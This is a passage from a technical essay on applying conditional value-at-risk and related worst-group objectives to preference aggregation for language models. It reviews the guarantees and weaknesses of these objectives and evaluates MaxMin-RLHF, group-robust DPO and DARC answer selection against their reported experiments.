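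1. The group's worst-served member is at least as well off as the worst-served person overall. The group's second-worst-served member is at least as well off as the second-worst-served person overall, and so on along both lines, because everyone in the group also belongs to the population.
2. The k worst-served members of the group therefore have an average utility at least as high as that of the k worst-served people overall, which is CVaR at α.
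3. The group's other members are at least as well off as those k, so including them can't lower the average.

Any group that makes up a fraction α of users has an average utility no lower than CVaR, regardless of who belongs to it. Under answer B at α = 0.3, CVaR is 5.33, so any 30% of users average at least 5.33, whether they are women, night-shift workers or people who share an opinion that no survey has measured.

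No higher floor is possible, because the k worst-served people are a group of the required size and their average is exactly CVaR. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this equivalence to check finished models. One example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied considerably between combinations of age and race. Checking age and race separately can miss this variation.

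Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group a developer wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of patients, so they would use α = 0.05. A developer can also set the lowest acceptable average and find the smallest share at which the guarantee holds. If that average is 5, answer A passes only for groups of at least 45% of the population, B for groups of at least 20%, and C for groups of any size.

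### Groups smaller than the tail

The guarantee does not extend to groups smaller than α, and CVaR can leave such a group worse off than the plain average would. At α = 0.3, CVaR picks B, which gives the smallest group, the group of ten, a utility of 4. The average would have picked A, which gives them 5.

This happens because the tail under B contains both the group of twenty and the group of ten, and CVaR averages over all thirty people. Moving from A to B raises each of the twenty by 4 and lowers each of the ten by 1, so the total gain of 80 outweighs the total loss of 10. A policy that gave ten people 0 and the other ninety 8 would also have a CVaR of 5.33 at α = 0.3, so we can learn little from a good score about how a tenth of the population fares.

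Setting α to 0.1 solves the problem here, because CVaR then picks C and the ten get 5. But some groups will be smaller than whatever α a developer chooses, and making α very small causes another problem. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) connects a CVaR-type objective to a 2020 analysis by Martínez and colleagues of classifiers that protect unknown groups. Under certain conditions, once the protected group is small enough, the best classifier assigns the same probability to every category, because one that favors any category will be wrong about some small set of cases, and every such set must be protected. The counterpart in a chatbot would be an answer so noncommittal that no small group strongly dislikes it.

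### Individuals or named groups

Williamson and Menon apply CVaR to named groups and treat CVaR over individuals as the special case in which each person is a group. The table shows how the choice of groups and weights changes the result in the running example. The last row assumes that each of the three original groups is half men and half women.

| What the tail is made of | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
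|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, α = 0.3 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 | B |
| The three groups, weighted by size, α = 0.3 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 | B |
| The three groups, weighted equally, α = 1/3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |
| Men and women, any α | 7.20 | 6.50 | 5.00 | A |

The first two rows agree only because everyone within a group has the same utility. When the groups have equal weights, the ten people count as much as the seventy, so a group's size no longer limits its protection. Williamson and Menon compare this to balanced error, a measure of a classifier's accuracy that gives each category equal weight however many cases it contains.

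The last row shows what happens when a developer names the wrong groups. Men and women have the same average under each answer, so CVaR across the two groups equals the plain average and is highest for A. Williamson and Menon define perfect fairness as equal average loss in every group, so all three answers count as perfectly fair to men and women, including the one that leaves twenty people at 2. When a developer weights groups by size, CVaR across groups is never lower than CVaR across individuals, because averaging within a group can hide a badly served person.

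A developer can combine the two approaches by measuring the tail within each group before comparing groups. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) similarly applies one risk measure to each component of a classifier's error, then a second, such as a mixture of the mean and CVaR, across the components. In the last row of the table, applying CVaR at α = 0.3 within each sex would restore the scores of 3.00, 5.33 and 5.00, and the choice of B.

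### Training without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) studies this problem for services such as speech recognition, where error rates are higher for speakers with minority accents. Users who get poor results tend to leave, so the next model trains on less data from people like them and serves those who remain even worse. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds of retraining to minimize average loss, the other group had almost disappeared.

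The method of Hashimoto and colleagues needs only a lower bound on the smallest group's share of users. It trains the model against the worst reweighting of the data that this bound allows. CVaR caps each person's weight, while their method caps the average squared deviation of the weights from equality. Both ignore losses below a threshold. Above it, CVaR counts each loss's excess over the threshold, and their method counts the square of that excess. Unlike CVaR, their method therefore gives the worst-served people more weight than others in the tail.

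They tested the method on a text autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets from one dialect, with suggestions from one of ten versions of the system, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. They used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. With the new method, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users staying rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

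This is better evidence than a reward model's score because people reported their own satisfaction. But the experimenters assigned the dialects, so many workers may not have been typing as they normally would. The language models were also very simple, predicting each word from the one before it.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. It treats whoever has high losses as the minority, and these people may not be the groups known to have suffered discrimination. The method works best when everyone in a group has the same loss. It works worst when a group with a low average loss includes a few people with high losses, because it may then improve results for that group instead of the one with the highest average loss.

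### How many people an audit needs

Naming more groups makes it harder to check how each one fares. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies tests for differences between a group's average result and the overall average. If the groups are equally common, the sample needed to test for the largest gap grows in proportion to the number of groups. The sample needed to test the CVaR of the gaps grows at most in proportion to about the square root of that number. For twenty attributes, this is roughly a thousand rather than a million, before multiplying by factors that depend on α and the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect.

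The auditor can use a smaller sample by comparing people who belong to the same group. If groups fare differently, two members of one group will have more similar results than two people chosen at random. The auditor needs only some such pairs, which appear once the sample size reaches about the square root of the number of groups, much as shared birthdays appear in a fairly small class. If the auditor can recruit at least two people from any chosen group, the required sample size no longer depends on the number of groups.

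The test gives weaker assurance in return. The CVaR of the gaps is never larger than the largest gap, so a failed test shows that some group is treated differently, but the test could still pass when one small group has a large gap. The gaps also ignore direction, so a group that is served unusually well can cause a failure.

### A community or scattered individuals

CVaR gives the same score whether the people in the tail share a grievance or have nothing in common, but the difference matters to people outside the tail. Suppose ten people in a hundred are badly served, and a change to the model can make anyone with a particular complaint 3 units better off and everyone else 0.1 units worse off.

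If the ten share one complaint, a single change gives them 30 units in total, and the other ninety people lose 9. If they have ten different complaints, the developer needs to make ten changes. Each of the ten then gains 3 from one change and loses a total of 0.9 from the other nine, so together they gain 21, while the other ninety lose 90. CVaR at α = 0.1 favours making the changes in both cases, provided the ninety stay above the tail, but the plain average favours it only when the complaint is shared.

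A developer can also respond more easily to a shared grievance. If the badly served people speak the same dialect or follow the same religion, the developer can consult them and find out what would help. People with no such group in common may benefit more from personal settings than from a change to everyone's model.

Li and colleagues' method can help distinguish the two cases. It trains a second model to use chosen attributes, such as age, income or language, to predict how well each person is served. It then averages the worst predictions and corrects for the second model's errors. Under answer B, if the attributes identify all three groups perfectly, the method gives the usual CVaR of 5.33 at α = 0.3. If they reveal nothing, the model predicts the plain average of 6.5 for everyone, so the tail average is also 6.5. A result close to the plain average therefore suggests that the badly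 served people have none of the recorded attributes in common.

People in the tail could share something nobody recorded, since demographic labels often miss much of the disagreement, as in Ali and colleagues' study. A developer can look for communities of opinion more directly by checking whether the same people are badly served on many prompts and whether they prefer the same alternatives.

### Careless ratings

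One objection to CVaR is that the lowest ratings may come from people who weren't paying attention. Suppose answer X gives everyone a utility of 7 and answer Y gives everyone 5. Five raters in a hundred click at random and happen to give X a 0 and Y a 10, while the others rate accurately. X still has the higher average, 6.65 to 5.25. But at α = 0.1, the tail for X contains five zeros and five sevens, so its CVaR is 3.5, while Y's is 5. CVaR therefore ranks Y above X, even though Y is worse for everyone.

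Measurement error also distorts the tail. If everyone's true utility is 7 and their ratings are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest tenth of ratings average about 5.2. Nobody is badly served, but the people with the most negative errors end up in the tail. An answer that is hard to rate will therefore look worse than an equally good one that is easy to rate.

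Small tails make all this worse because they contain few people. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* reviews an error bound for CVaR that depends mainly on α multiplied by the number of examples, so halving α requires about twice as much data for the same bound. In Li and colleagues' bounds, which also allow for errors in the predictions, it requires about four times as much.

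A simple outlier-robust variant discards the lowest few per cent of ratings and averages the next fraction α. Discarding the lowest 5% in the first example gives X a score of 7 and Y a score of 5, which is the right order. But the same step would discard the ratings of five people if X really did leave them at 0. Hashimoto and colleagues note this conflict in their own method, since robust statistics usually rejects extreme cases, while protecting an unknown minority means giving them more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could do both.

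Collecting more data about each person can separate carelessness from dissatisfaction, which trimming can't do. If each person rates 25 similar responses and the developer averages each person's ratings before finding the tail, random errors shrink to a fifth of their size. The lowest tenth in the example with normal errors then averages about 6.6 instead of 5.2. A developer can also screen raters with questions that have known answers, such as which of two texts contains a spelling mistake. This removes careless people regardless of their opinions, whereas dropping anyone who often disagrees with the majority would remove the minority that CVaR is supposed to protect.

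### Exaggerated complaints

People who want more influence can also exaggerate their dissatisfaction. At α = 0.3, the group of ten gets 4 from B, the winning answer, and would get 5 from C. If they all rate B at 0, its CVaR falls from 5.33 to 4, and C wins with 5. Each of the ten then gains one unit, each of the twenty loses one, and each of the seventy loses two.

Averages are vulnerable to the same tactic. On a scale from 0 to 10, the group of twenty can rate A at 0 and B at 10 instead of 2 and 6. A's average then falls to 6.8 and B's rises to 7.3, so B wins. But CVaR gives each person more leverage. With a hundred people, one rating can move the average by at most 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.1 by as much as 1. Under maximin, a single person can block any answer by rating it 0, unless someone else has rated every alternative 0.

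If everyone exaggerates, CVaR can fail to protect the tail. Suppose each person gives 10 to the answer or answers they like best and 0 to the rest. At α = 0.3, A scores 3.33 and both B and C score 0. The developer then releases A, which the twenty people honestly rate 2, although CVaR with honest ratings would have chosen an answer they rate 6.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In 2025 Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that existing RLHF methods, including some designed for pluralistic alignment, are not strategyproof. Even one strategic annotator can push the trained policy arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. They also proved that any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. Their alternative is approximately strategyproof and uses the median of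 the annotators' estimated preferences.

A median is hard to manipulate because making an extreme report more extreme doesn't move it. For the same reason, it doesn't respond to how badly an honest minority fares, so a developer can't simply add a median to a rule designed to protect the tail.

The risk of exaggerated ratings depends on who the raters are. Paid contractors have little reason to exaggerate, since they seldom know α, the competing answers or how others have rated, and they may never use the product. Users who depend on the product have more reason to exaggerate, and an organised campaign could coordinate its members' ratings. Choosing raters at random makes such campaigns harder. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings prevents people from overstating how much they dislike an answer, but comparisons don't provide the utility levels that CVaR requires.

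### Hostile values

Some people may be dissatisfied because a model won't help them harm or demean others. CVaR does not account for why someone's utility is low, so it appears to give these people priority.

CVaR partly resists answers that please one group by insulting another, if the insulted people are also among those it counts. Suppose answer H pleases the group of ten by insulting the group of twenty. It gives the ten people 8, the twenty 0 and the seventy 7. H's average is 5.7, higher than C's. At α = 0.1 or 0.3, however, CVaR ranks H below A, B and C, because the insulted people fill all of the tail at 0.1 and most of it at 0.3.

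This resistance fails when the aggregation leaves out the victims' utilities. A model that gives parenting advice gets feedback from parents but seldom from their children. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. If those adults are the least satisfied users of a model that advises against hitting children, CVaR favours changing the advice.

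Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should settle certain norms before aggregating preferences. They mainly criticize aggregation in general, and many of their examples are views held by majorities. The argument applies even more strongly to CVaR, because a small dissatisfied group is enough to change the result.

Kazeev and Phan propose that a model should pursue competence, meaning success at what the user is trying to achieve, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A developer may not relax these limits to make users more satisfied. If no helpful answer stays within the limits, the model should refuse. Kazeev and Phan otherwise welcome pluralism in matters such as language and etiquette, and in real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation. A model could adapt career advice to a culture that values family obligations highly, but it could not help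 someone pay a bribe, even where bribery is common.

A developer could combine this proposal with CVaR by removing every answer that breaks the norms and choosing the remaining answer with the highest CVaR. But the people who wanted H would still be counted. If the ten hostile people get only 1 from each of A, B and C, they fill the tail at α = 0.1, and all three answers tie with a CVaR of 1. The group of twenty then loses its protection against A.

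One solution is to measure each person's regret relative to the best answer that the norms permit. The ten people then have no regret under any of the three answers, because no permitted answer would suit them better, so they no longer determine the choice. Harsanyi's more direct solution, proposed for utilitarianism, was to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy or malice. A developer who did the same would have to infer people's motives from their ratings.

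Pluralists object that someone has to set the floor, and that a floor presented as universal may only reflect the values of those who set it. Kazeev and Phan accept that their view comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each of their norms is judged by something other than popularity. For example, the facts determine whether a statement is accurate, and a model's own estimates show whether it is stating its beliefs honestly. They add that "aggregate preference" isn't democratic either, because it depends on whom the developer happened to pay for annotations.

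This reply works well for accuracy but less well for the most dangerous values. Kazeev and Phan report that corporal punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and that 67 countries criminalise same-sex relations. They define the rule of law as predictable and uniform application, not obedience to every statute, but a state can apply a cruel law that way. An honest, accurate and lawful model could still help someone treat others cruelly. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. Those limits require a judgement about what counts as harm, and people disagree about that as they do about other values.

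Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This matters especially to small groups with unpopular views. If the people who draw the floor mistake such a view for a hostile one, they remove the answers that would have served the group, and a rule based on regret then counts its members as having lost nothing.

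## Methods tested on language models

Several methods aim to make language models serve dissatisfied people better. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then trains one language model to raise the reward of the group that scores lowest. Group Robust Preference Optimization gives extra weight in training to the groups whose choices the model predicts worst. DARC leaves the model unchanged and chooses more cautiously among the model's answers. DARC has the best evidence from human raters, but that evidence is about badly answered prompts and doesn't establish whether dissatisfied people are served better.

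### What pooled feedback costs a minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a theorem about ordinary RLHF. When a developer pools comparisons from several groups, the share of choices for response A is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by how much data each group supplies. Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and picks A over B 90% of the time, while a minority supplies the rest and picks A 20% of the time. The pooled share is 76%, so a reward model that fits it is wrong by 14 percentage points for the majority and 56 for the minority.

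The theorem follows this error through to the finished model. It defines a group's alignment gap as

best score any policy could achieve for the group − score of the policy trained on pooled data,

where both scores use the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for drift. For the group with the most distinctive preferences, the gap can't fall below a certain size. That minimum rises as the group's preferences move further from everyone else's and as its share of the data shrinks. It falls as the price of drift, β, goes up, because a model that stays close to its starting point has less room to favour anybody. More data doesn't help, since the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons.

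The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result doesn't show that their own method, MaxMin-RLHF, does better. The benchmark for each group is a policy built for that group alone. When two groups want different things, no single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, can match both benchmarks. The theorem identifies which group loses most from pooling, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should give up some of the majority's reward to help that group.

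### Finding the groups and raising the lowest

Preference datasets rarely record which group an annotator belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from people's choices. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps until it converges:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
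2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

This requires a record of who made each comparison, and enough comparisons from each person to tell the groups apart.

The language model's training objective is then

maximise over π: [the lowest, across groups u, of the average of r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r_u is group u's reward model and the average covers prompts x and the responses y that the policy samples. In each round, the algorithm measures every group's average reward, finds the lowest and takes one training step to raise it. Another group may be lowest in the next round.

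With two equally weighted groups, the lower average reward is also the CVaR across groups at any α up to 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF can therefore be seen as the most cautious version of a tail measure over groups. It doesn't protect badly served individuals within a group, because the group's average reward can be high even when theirs is low.

The MaxMin-RLHF objective averages over prompts before it compares groups, which makes it an ex ante rule. Suppose an assistant receives two kinds of request equally often. One policy gives the first group a reward of 8 and the second group 0 on one kind of request, and the reverse on the other. A second policy gives both groups 3 on every request. MaxMin-RLHF selects the first policy, because each group averages 4. A rule that took the minimum across groups on each prompt before averaging would score the first policy 0 and the second 3, so it would select the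 second. Averaging first seems reasonable for an assistant that people use every day, but it is harder to defend if one kind of request is about restaurants and the other about medical emergencies.

A more serious weakness is that each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero. Suppose the current policy earns an average reward of 2 from the first group's model and 1 from the second's, so the algorithm trains for the second group. If every score in the second model were 5 higher, it would train for the first instead. The published algorithm does not put the reward models on a common scale, so its choice of the worst-off group is partly arbitrary.

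### Results for majorities and minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, using film reviews. A simulated majority, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive text, and a simulated minority preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, the test involved little conflict between the groups. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so one review could satisfy both.

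The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposed tastes. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair disagreed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. The team used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in place of human annotators, giving it a description of each taste and collecting its choices.

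A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices poorly when the groups were unequal in size. For the two groups that differed over difficulty, it correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were the same size. At two to one, its accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, no better than guessing. At ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, worse than guessing.

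The team then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, judged by each group's preferences. Where the two groups in a pair differ in size, the majority is listed first.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
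| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Averaged over the three pairs, MaxMin-RLHF won 57% of comparisons for the minority, compared with 45% for a single reward trained on ten-to-one data. The majority also did slightly better (57% against 55%).

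That comparison overstates the method's advantage. The team fitted MaxMin-RLHF's two reward models to 60 simulated users split evenly between the groups, so the fair comparison is with the single reward model trained on an even split. The second group's average advantage shrinks to about four points in that comparison. With 50 prompts, one standard error on a win rate is about seven points, so a four-point difference could easily be chance.

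By the fourth iteration, the clustering algorithm had placed every user in the right group. But the team had told it to look for two groups, the correct number. GPT-4 had also followed one clear instruction for each group, whereas real annotators have mixed and overlapping tastes. The experiment doesn't show how MaxMin-RLHF would perform if a minority were outnumbered ten to one, which would leave that group's reward model with far less data.

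The same model beat Tulu2-7B both for readers who wanted answers a child could follow and for readers who wanted answers only a specialist could understand. It can't have moved far towards both preferences, so training may instead have improved its answers in ways that both groups' simulated judges rewarded.

### More general and cheaper versions

Later work changed the rule for combining groups. Zhong and colleagues' multi-party approach can maximise Nash welfare instead of the minimum across groups, and Xiong and Singh's method covers the whole family of power means.

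Computation is another problem, because MaxMin-RLHF has to train a language model against several reward models at once, and a developer who adds a group has to train again. The shortcut for weighted averages that Xiong and Singh describe requires less computation. A developer trains one policy per group, then multiplies the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its group's weight. The developer then only has to find the weights that make the lowest group score as high as possible. *MPO* (2025), short for Mixing Preference Optimization, combines existing policies in this way and searches for the weights without retraining a language model from scratch.

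Multiplying policies can favor a compromise that averaging them would rarely produce. Suppose a blunt answer is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, a gentle answer is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.8 to both. The starting model gives each answer a third of the time, and β is 0.1. Each group's own policy then gives that group's favorite answer 88% of the time and the compromise 12% of the time. Averaging the two policies, which amounts to alternating between them, still produces the compromise only 12% of the time. Multiplying them with equal weights produces it 91% of the time, because each of the other answers has a tiny probability under one of the policies.

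Multiplying the policies' probabilities is exact for whole responses. Language models generate one token at a time, however, and multiplying the probabilities at each token is only an approximation. The shortcut also has the same scale problem, because which group is lowest still depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero.

### Weighting the group with the highest loss

A developer can avoid that zero by comparing training losses instead of rewards. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built such a method on DPO. (They abbreviate it to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the better-known training algorithm with those initials.) For one comparison, the DPO loss is

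−log σ(β × h), where h = log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)].

The quantity h measures how far training has moved the model towards the response the person chose and away from the one they rejected. Before training, h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β × h rises to 3, the loss falls to 0.05. If β × h instead falls to −1, meaning the model has moved the wrong way, the loss rises to 1.31. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, while the group-robust version minimises the average loss of the group whose average is highest.

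Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and adjusts it gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a group with probability proportional to the amount of data it supplied, then draw one of its comparisons.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
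3. Update the language model on that comparison, with a step proportional to the group's weight times N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for the algorithm drawing small groups less often. The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a persistent gap soon has a large effect. If two groups' losses stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 and η were 0.1, the first group would have about seven times the second's weight after 50 steps. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best achievable worst-group loss when training changes only the model's final layer. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

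### Why a high loss is not low utility

A group's loss does not depend on where zero is set on its reward scale, because adding a constant to all its rewards leaves the loss unchanged. But the loss measures how well the model predicts the group's choices, which is different from how well the model serves the group.

Suppose the members of one group split 60–40 on every pair of responses, and the members of another split 95–5. Even a model that predicts these splits perfectly has an average loss of 0.67 on the first group and 0.20 on the second. Training that minimizes only the highest group loss would keep prioritizing the first group after its loss could fall no further. It would also allow the second group's loss to be as high as 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of an untrained model. The first group gets priority because its members disagree with one another, even if all of them are fairly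 content.

The loss also depends only on pairs that people have already compared. If both responses in a pair are bad, a model can get a low loss by ranking the less bad one higher, and people may still dislike what it writes.

The method is also limited in what it can show about conflicting values, because it adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer a question one way for Nigeria and another way for Japan. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a policy flexible enough to do this perfectly, the max-min objective has the same solution as ordinary RLHF. Each group gets the policy that is best for it, and no group has to give anything up for another. The extra weights matter only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time, and may learn some groups' preferences better than others'.

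### Five countries' opinions

Ramesh and colleagues first ran simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons. They compared their method, which uses adaptive weights, with ordinary DPO and with a simpler correction that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction did nearly as well as their method. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, the simpler correction had no effect, but the adaptive weights helped. Their method's advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both ways. They report no significant benefit when the groups are balanced and equally easy to learn.

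The language-model test used Gemma-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, and survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data included between 309 and 712 multiple-choice questions per country. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the chosen response and a random alternative was the rejected one. Training used a variant of DPO that targets a fixed gap between the two responses, which discourages overconfidence in the model.

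Over five runs, the group-robust version reduced the loss for the worst-served country, ranked more of that country's preference pairs correctly, and narrowed the gap between countries. Two countries were already behind before preference training began, and the algorithm gave them more weight as training went on.

This is evidence that adaptive weights can even out a model's accuracy across countries. The results don't cover minorities within a country, because the team built the pairs in a way that removed minority opinions. An opinion held by 55% of respondents produced the same training data as one held by 95%. The team also tested whether the model ranked survey answers correctly, but didn't ask anyone in those countries to use it.

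Ramesh and colleagues accept that protecting only the worst group may lower average performance too much. They propose a compromise,

(1 − χ) × weighted average of the groups' losses + χ × highest group loss, with χ between 0 and 1.

This has the same form as the mixture of the mean and CVaR. They leave open how a developer should choose χ.

### Choosing among answers without retraining

DARC, by Zou and colleagues, changes only which answer the user sees, whereas those two methods change the language model itself. The model writes several candidate answers to a prompt (16 in the automated tests), and a reward model scores them. The usual approach, best-of-K, picks the candidate with the highest score. DARC estimates a distribution of scores for each candidate and picks the one with the highest entropic value, the smooth measure that gives low scores extra weight.

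A variant called DARC-ε keeps every candidate whose entropic value is within a small margin, ε, of the best, then picks the one whose scores vary least. Suppose three candidates have entropic values of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. With ε set to 0.25, DARC-ε keeps the first two and picks the second. The third has the lowest standard deviation, but its entropic value is too far below the best. Another variant, DARC-τ, limits how far a candidate's entropic value may fall below its mean.

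Ideally, several people would score each candidate, but no chatbot can consult a panel before each reply. Zou and colleagues instead have another language model reword each candidate about eight times without changing its meaning, and the reward model scores every version. If the scores vary widely, DARC treats the candidate as one that people would disagree about. These scores add only about 2% to the response time, since generating the candidates takes far longer.

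### What human raters thought

Zou and colleagues then asked people to rate the selected answers from 0 to 10, with five raters per answer. The raters did not know which method had chosen each answer. In the table, the "worst tenth" is the average over the 10% of prompts with the lowest mean ratings. The right-hand columns cover the 20% of prompts on which people disagreed most.

| Method | Mean, all prompts | Worst tenth, all prompts | Mean, disputed prompts | Worst tenth, disputed prompts |
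|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 6.10 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 7.43 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 7.60 |
| Model trained to resist labelling errors, with best-of-K | 8.17 | 7.20 | 8.25 | 7.02 |

DARC-ε improved the mean, and it improved the tail more. The specially trained model in the last row had a slightly higher mean over all prompts but a worse tail. Applying DARC-ε to that model's answers left the mean almost unchanged, at 8.15, and raised the tail from 7.20 to 7.60. Choosing answers cautiously can therefore improve the tail even when the model has already been specially trained.

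The gains were largest where raters disagreed most. Zou and colleagues sorted prompts into fifths by how much raters had differed over the best-of-K answer. In the fifth with the least disagreement, DARC-ε raised the mean rating by 0.13, and most comparisons were ties. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it raised the mean by 1.04, with 51 wins, 45 ties and 4 losses. This sorting may exaggerate the trend because most ratings were high, so one stray low rating would both put a prompt in the high-disagreement group and lower the best-of-K answer's mean there.

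The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. The main results show a gain of 0.52 points for DARC-ε, but an appendix presented as a reanalysis of the same human ratings shows an average gain of only 0.13, and 0.35 on the disputed prompts.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, was in itself a violation against the American people. The best-of-K answer argued forcefully that it was, and its five ratings were 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε chose a calm account of the agency's legal position, which received 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The rater who had given 1 gave this answer 8, and the rater who had given 9 gave it 7. A tail measure over people is meant to favour this kind of exchange, in which the most satisfied person loses a little and the least satisfied gains a lot.

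Other examples have little to do with values. In one, a user asked for the third verse of a pop song. The best-of-K answer was a muddled account of the song's structure followed by text resembling its lyrics, while the DARC-ε answer was that the song has no third verse, with a refusal to reproduce any lyrics. In another, best-of-K chose a long-winded explanation of a mathematical identity over a short one.

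### What rewording may measure

The least certain part of DARC is its use of the spread of a reward model's scores across rewordings as a substitute for human disagreement. Zou and colleagues compared this spread with the spread of people's ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means both measures put the prompts in the same order. The correlation fell to 0.41 after they controlled for answer length and mean reward. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the widest spread of scores, compared with 20 expected by chance.

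The rewordings therefore reveal something about disagreement, but they may not detect conflicts of values directly. A rewording is supposed to preserve meaning, so if an answer takes one side of a dispute over gun control, every rewording takes the same side. A reward model that favours that side could give all of them the same high score, and DARC would then measure no risk, even if half the users would hate the answer.

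The variation in scores across rewordings reflects the reward model's reaction to style, which can differ from how much people disagree. In one example from Zou and colleagues, all the raters agreed about the answer to a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, but its reward scores varied widely with formatting and phrasing. In another, the answer to a probability question broke off before giving the result. Raters disagreed sharply about how to mark it, but its reward scores did not vary at all. Zou and colleagues present the measure as a way to flag prompts for closer attention, not as a calibrated estimate of how much people disagree.

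This suggests another explanation for the higher human ratings, which is that DARC mainly corrects the reward model's mistakes. That would help everyone, including people who agree with one another. Best-of-K picks the answer with the highest score, so it tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. If an answer scores well only because of a lucky turn of phrase, its score will fall when it is reworded. Consistent with this explanation, people preferred DARC-ε's answers even though the reward model scored them slightly lower on average than best-of-K's (4.46 against 4.53 in one test with an 8-billion-parameter model).

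The choice of rewordings affects the result. When half the rewordings also removed flattery, padding and rigid formatting, the correlation with human disagreement rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67. On prompts chosen to expose such surface effects, it rose from 0.46 to 0.57. The score for the worst tenth of all prompts rose from 7.62 to 7.71, while the mean fell from 8.08 to 7.96. The figures for the original rewordings exactly match those for DARC-ε in the main human test, so the answers in that test were apparently chosen by scoring rewordings, not by consulting a separate panel of people.

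### How close these tests come to CVaR over people

DARC's "worst tenth" is a CVaR at α = 0.1 taken over prompts. The five ratings of each answer are averaged before the lowest-scoring prompts are selected. If the same five people rated every answer, with four always giving 9 and the fifth always giving 2, every prompt would have a mean of 7.6. The worst tenth would therefore also average 7.6, almost exactly the figure DARC-ε achieved, while the CVaR over people at α = 0.2 would be 2.

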